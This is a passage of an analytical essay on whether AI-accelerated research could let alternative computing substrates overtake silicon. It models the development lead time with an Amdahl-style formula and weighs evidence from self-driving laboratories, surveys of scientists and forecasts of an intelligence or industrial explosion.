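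Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, found the same split in one magazine's forecasts. From 2001 to 2005, MIT's Technology Review picked 40 technologies it expected to profoundly affect the economy. About a decade later, four had annual sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. All four had benefited from better chips or a faster internet. Nanowires, quantum wires and "universal memory" each had sales below $100 million. The magazine had also missed smartphones, tablets and cloud computing, which came more from cheaper components than from new science.

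Funk's measure, sales after ten to 15 years, is a harsh test for a new material, because the successful replacements took 13 to 34 years to win most of their markets. But it is a fairer test of the forecasts, because Technology Review had said "soon", as had most of the people who forecast the end of silicon.

Forecasts about silicon were also partly self-fulfilling. In 1965 Moore extended a line through a few data points and predicted that chips would go from about 60 components to 60,000 in ten years, which was close. He recalled that companies later treated the curve as a schedule, because anyone who fell behind it would have higher costs and slower products. When they saw that a new generation arrived every three years, they tried to get ahead by moving to a two-year cycle. Equipment makers and materials suppliers could then use the industry's roadmap to see what the next generation would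 need. No rival substrate had a schedule that so many companies were already spending money to meet.

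## How far greater intelligence could shorten the time

A rival technology that went from device demonstration to volume sales in five years instead of 25 would have far less silicon progress to overtake. Some AI researchers expect AI to speed up technical work at least fivefold. Whether it could do so here depends on which tasks take up the 25 years.

### Splitting up the lead time

Developing a new substrate takes three kinds of work: thinking (theory, design, simulation and deciding what to try next), making and measuring samples, and building factories and winning users. If greater intelligence speeds up each kind by its own factor, the new lead time is the sum of each part divided by its speed-up:

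T_new = T₁/s₁ + T₂/s₂ + T₃/s₃

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lead time of 25 years splits 30/40/30 between the three.

| Illustrative case | Thinking (years) | Making and measuring (years) | Factories and users (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.08 | 10 | 7.5 | 17.6 |
| Experiments also 5 times faster, building 2 times | 0.08 | 2 | 3.75 | 5.8 |

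Making thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times would save only another 25 days. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after the same Gene Amdahl who had doubts about gallium arsenide. He pointed out in 1967 that extra processors can't shorten the part of a program that has to run in sequence.

The 30/40/30 split is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. Thinking 100 times faster would cut 25 years to about 10 if thinking took 60% of the time, but only to about 22.5 if it took 10%.

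The formula also omits the fact that better thinking can reduce the amount of laboratory work. A batch of wafers takes about three months to pass through a modern fab, so ten years allow about 40 batches in a row, each designed using the results of the last. If better predictions made 30 of them unnecessary, the work would take two and a half years, even though each batch would still take three months. Trying several variants in one batch also saves time if they answer questions that would otherwise have waited for a later batch.

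Some waiting is hard to avoid, though, because chipmakers have to show that a chip will last for years. They heat samples to age them quickly. With a commonly assumed activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so a standard test of 1,000 hours (six weeks) represents nearly nine years of use. The activation energy for a new material is unknown until someone has run tests at several temperatures. HP's and Caltech's rotaxane molecules would lose a stored bit within seconds at 85°C, so they could hardly have been tested this way.

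### Where the time went in the past cases

No one kept records that would divide the past lead times exactly, so the following classification is a judgement based on the case histories.

| Substrate | What held it up most | What better thinking might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | Making and measuring, and a cache nobody managed to design | Found the limits on memory and reset earlier |
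| Gallium arsenide | Manufacture and users | Shown that the material's advantage was small |
| Light | Physics: the switches used too much energy | Stopped work on general-purpose logic earlier |
| DNA | Physics: the amount of DNA doubles with each added variable | Stopped work on large searches earlier |
| Single molecules | Making and measuring | Suggested the decisive control experiment earlier |
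| Carbon nanotubes | Making: sorting and placing the tubes | Found better chemistry with fewer trials |
| Memristors | Making uniform arrays, then cost and users | Narrowed the search for materials |

Thinking was not clearly the slowest part in any of the seven cases. But in several, people knew the fatal flaw early or could have worked it out. Keyes and Armstrong published the energy objection to optical logic 21 years before Bell Labs showed its optical processor. Within months of Adleman's experiment, critics worked out how much DNA a large search would need. Better judgement might have saved decades of work on these two ideas.

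Stopping a hopeless project early frees money and people, but it brings a successful substrate closer only if they move to a better candidate. In these cases, someone had already done the analysis, and sponsors went ahead anyway. An AI system that repeated Keyes's argument in 1985 would have made little difference unless the sponsors had trusted it more than they trusted Keyes.

Low-cost AI review of proposals might still help. Unlike the sceptics Landauer described, an AI reviewer has no career to protect, and it could check every proposal for gain, fan-out and heat before anyone paid for a laboratory.

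James Evans and colleagues asked scientists to rate ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 replied. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that reasoning models explored a wider range of hypotheses than simpler ones, but no model proposed a null hypothesis, meaning that the supposed cause has no effect, without being asked. HP's molecular programme needed a null hypothesis to test whether rotaxane's moving ring mattered at all. Scientists can ask a model for null hypotheses, so this weakness may be easy to fix.

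### The case for a large acceleration

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made an influential version of the optimistic case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, and asking what else limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains nothing from more pilots once it has run out of planes. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints and the laws of physics.

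Even with those limits, Amodei expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argued that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress, and that many of them could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He also thought greater intelligence would gradually make it possible to work around the other limits, such as by designing better instruments and experiments.

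Amodei was writing mainly about biology, so applying his tenfold figure to computer hardware is a stretch. In the illustrative example, a tenfold acceleration would cut the time to 2.5 years. To reach that, making, measuring, building and selling would all have to go about seven times faster, even if thinking took almost no time.

Some readers found Amodei too cautious. A commenter quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* didn't see how anyone could be confident that there were no ways to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks Amodei described. This is a fair point, but nobody can be confident that such methods exist either.

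Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the more radical case. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to start after the growth in machine intelligence and to proceed more slowly, in three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories without human labour, and finally nanotechnology takes over. They think the amount of physical labour could ultimately double in days.

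This argument addresses the third term of the formula. Damon Binder, a physicist by training, used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* gives his main result as a doubling roughly every year, even with heavy regulation. If the capacity to build factories grew at that rate, work that would take 7.5 years at today's capacity would take about 2.6 years, because most of it would be done near the end, when capacity is greater. If experiments also ran five times faster, the illustrative total would fall to 4.7 years.

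Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, discusses doubling times as short as a week. With a one-week doubling time, 7.5 years of building would take about eight weeks on the same calculation, which is less time than one batch of wafers now spends in a fab. The calculation is no longer useful at that speed, because it treats factory building as one large quantity of labour, when in practice one step often has to wait for another.

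These are estimates of what is possible under certain assumptions. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion could happen but had said very little about how likely it was. The starting assumption, that AI and robots can do all the physical work, would need the most evidence.

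### The case that people and organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect rapid progress in AI and call advanced AI transformative. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. Two of them had already set out a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" didn't mean minor.

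Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They then ask whether simulation or different institutions could make trials faster.

A new memory chip faces similar delays. A phone maker wants evidence that the chip will keep working for years, a second supplier in case the first one fails, and software that makes use of it. All of this takes time, even without a regulator. Optane had working memory cells but lost billions for lack of buyers.

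History only partly supports them. The successful replacements took a median of 15.5 years after their first product to win most of their market, but hearing aids switched to transistors in about two years. An operator of AI data centres, which buys chips by the hundred thousand and writes much of its own software, could probably switch faster than a 1980s mainframe maker's customers.

The disagreement is largely about who would do the work. The third term in the formula may hardly change if people still run the laboratories, approve the factories and choose the products. If AI systems did most of this themselves, fewer people would have to change their habits, but neither side has an example of that happening.

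### Eighteen times the research for the same pace

The chip industry's history is a rough test of how much adding brainpower speeds up progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping chip density doubling about every two years had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

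The data run to 2014, which gives about 21 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took around 14% more research than the one before. If research effort suddenly rose 100-fold and stayed there, and the 14% rule continued to hold, the first doubling would take a week instead of two years, but each later one would take longer. Ten years would bring about 32 doublings instead of the usual five, so 100 times the effort would bring only about six times the progress.

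Even thirty-two doublings of density are impossible for flat silicon chips, because a chip about four billion times denser would have more transistors in a layer than the layer has atoms.

The result is less discouraging for AI than it looks, for two reasons. Bloom and co-authors counted "researchers" by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on equipment also raises the count. Some of the 18-fold increase therefore reflects costlier experiments rather than harder thinking. The figure also describes a mature technology, and thousands of engineers had already tried the easy improvements. A substrate that only a few laboratories have studied may have plenty of them left.

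On the other hand, the optimistic case depends on added effort speeding up research, but in this field it mostly kept research going. If an automated research workforce has to share the same test equipment, returns could fall faster than the figure of 14% per doubling suggests.

### Proofs and samples

AI has made its fastest scientific progress where checking results requires no laboratory equipment. In 2026 AI systems proved several mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, including one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his old field, and Anthropic's model Claude did it within about a month. He wanted a test of heavy computation because nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it. Von Hippel (2026) writes in *Yes, Claude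 can do Nine Loops* that researchers knew in principle how to do the calculation, but it had seemed out of reach.

A new switch is harder to check. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* contrasts a proof, which can be checked using formal rules alone, with a predicted protein function, which somebody has to test in a living system. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They report that in their own trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

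Speeding up only some research tasks can move the bottleneck to others. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 45 hours, that could raise output by almost a fifth if the time goes back into equally useful research. But according to Hall, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

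Checking AI output takes up part of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the surveyed scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) lists the validation of AI-generated ideas first among the questions for policymakers and science funders.

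In the most ambitious scenario modelled in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), AI does every part of a research project that isn't physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that output in this scenario rises 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work.

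The lead-time formula gives a lower answer. If 40% of the work stays at its old speed and the rest takes no time, output rises by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 times. The difference probably arises because Anthropic holds the research budget constant, so money saved on thinking can pay for more people to do lab work. This is a useful correction to the formula, which leaves out money. With present AI and wide adoption, the model's gain for chemistry is 1.41 times. All these figures are modelled, and according to Radar Digital the model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials.

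*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found that 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. All of them had joined a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so few confirmed sceptics are likely to have taken part. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT, but in most of the past cases, faster reading and writing would affect only the smallest term of the formula.

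### Automated materials laboratories

Automated laboratories are meant to shorten the second term, making and measuring. In these "self-driving" laboratories, software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to help pick the next one. They are most directly relevant to new substrates, because problems with materials delayed superconductors, nanotubes and memristors.

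*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many experiments these labs save. Its main measure is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the lab's software needs. The median across the literature was six. For example, someone who tests samples at random has an even chance of finding one in the best 1% within 69 tries, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. With an acceleration factor of six, the software would need about 12.

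The factor tended to be higher when there were more conditions to adjust, which is encouraging for chip processes, since they have hundreds of steps. But the studies usually compared the software with random sampling, and competent chemists don't choose experiments at random. Adesiji and colleagues say the real state of the art outside these laboratories is people choosing the experiments, and relatively few studies compared the software with people. Many comparisons also reused old data instead of running new experiments. Six is therefore probably too high an estimate of the saving over a skilled researcher, at least in the number of experiments.

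Robots also save time on each experiment. A team led by Edward Sargent built equipment that tests 30 catalysts in two hours. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that the team found a record-performing catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene in five weeks, and estimates that conventional work would have taken 60 weeks. That would be a twelvefold speed-up, though nobody did the conventional search for comparison.

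Such a gain can still be small relative to the whole lead time. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) says that a laboratory discovery typically takes 10 to 20 years to become a commercial product, and that self-driving laboratories could greatly shorten this. If the discovery took 60 weeks out of 15 years, cutting it to five weeks would save 7% of the total. To shorten the total greatly, the laboratories would also have to speed up the work that follows the discovery.

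The best-known example, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, also shows the risk of going faster than anyone can check. In 2023 the lab, which makes inorganic powders, was reported by its team to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days of independent operation. Chemistry World reported that Robert Palgrave of University College London soon found "very serious problems" with the analysis, and that Leslie Schoop of Princeton joined him in a fuller critique. The journal later published an *Author Correction*. According to a summary of it, a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The correction also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science.

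Most of the compounds survived re-analysis, so the robots did useful work. But the re-analysis took human experts far longer than the 17 days of experiments. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the A-Lab was working through experiments at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

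Other laboratories are still at an early stage or have results that are self-reported. The University of Toronto has 50 self-driving laboratories. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026) describes the project as still in its build phase, and says a company that came out of it found cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times faster than conventional methods. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Mistakes also do more harm than in software. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

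For new kinds of chip, the most relevant work may be on thin films. *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development* describes a platform at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that investigates thousands of material variants for solar cells and other devices that convert between light and electricity. A platform like this might have helped HP's engineers, who were still searching the periodic table for a good memristor material six years after announcing the device, to finish their search sooner. Sorting nanotubes is a similar problem, with a result that is easy to measure and a manageable number of conditions to vary.

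Simulation can rule out some samples before anyone makes them. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) describes AI agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish. But Zhiling Zheng, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, says in the university's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* that AI already predicts new structures well, while most bench scientists are more interested in making the materials. Nanotube researchers likewise knew what a good array would look like but struggled to produce one.

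The best recent evidence that greater intelligence could reduce dead ends comes from biology. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 chosen targets, and 22% to 35% of the individual designs worked. If designs fail independently, a laboratory that makes ten of them at the 22% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success.

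Unlike a drug developer, who needs only one design that works, a chipmaker needs nearly every one of a billion devices to work, so even a 99% success rate is useless. To learn how to reach the rate a large chip requires, researchers must make large numbers of devices on realistic equipment and find out why some fail. None of the automated laboratories above has done that for a new substrate.

### Silicon gets faster too

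Whether a rival technology can overtake silicon depends on more than its own lead time, because the companies that improve silicon can use the same AI. If silicon doubles in density every three years and the rival needs ten years to reach the market, silicon will be about ten times denser by then. The table shows how that changes if AI speeds up one side more than the other.

| Speed-up of the rival's development | Speed-up of silicon's progress | Silicon's gain before the rival arrives |
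|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 times |
| 5 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 times | 5 times | 320 times |

If AI speeds up work on silicon and on an alternative substrate equally, the alternative arrives eight years sooner but is no better placed to replace silicon. Its prospects therefore depend on which of the two AI helps more.

Silicon has the advantage in data and tools, since its engineers have decades of measurements, accurate simulators and factories to test ideas in. AI is already contributing in small ways. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits to remove from a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit, and that Google was building the change into an upcoming AI chip. Bigger claims have been harder to confirm. Google reported in 2021 that a learning system could lay out the blocks of a chip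 in under six hours, but in 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego found that older methods generally did at least as well in its tests. Google replied that the group had not trained the system properly.

Physical limits favour silicon's rivals, because if silicon transistors can't shrink much more, greater intelligence can't do much to shrink them, however good the data. It can still improve circuits, packaging and software, which would make existing silicon more useful and raise the standard a rival has to meet. The row with a 320-fold gain is therefore unlikely for density, but the second row is quite plausible for the price and performance of whole computers.

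Optical chips show another limit on what design can do. Engineers can simulate light in a small structure very accurately, so they have used software to find shapes that no human would draw. In 2015 a Stanford group used this method to make a device under 3 micrometres across that separates two wavelengths. Such software can quickly design smaller and better optical parts, which helps optical links. But it doesn't by itself let one weak beam switch another, and the lack of such switching was the objection to optical logic.

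### Working without winning

The case histories cover attempts to replace silicon in a market, which is harder than computing at all. None of the seven attempts succeeded, but superconducting, gallium arsenide, nanotube and DNA machines have all computed something, so that record would badly understate the chance that a substrate can compute.

The difference matters for forecasts about very capable AI. A government or company that wanted a special-purpose machine and didn't care about the price could do without most of the third term in the formula, because it would need no mass market, no second supplier and perhaps no large factory. The US National Security Agency was in roughly that position when it helped pay for IBM's superconducting programme.

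A special buyer still has to prefer the new machine to a room full of silicon computers. For the Josephson computer, this looked possible in 1978 and much less so by 1983. The technical requirements also remain even without a mass market. A builder who needs just one general-purpose optical computer still has to find a switch with enough gain at a low enough energy, and then make a great many that behave alike.
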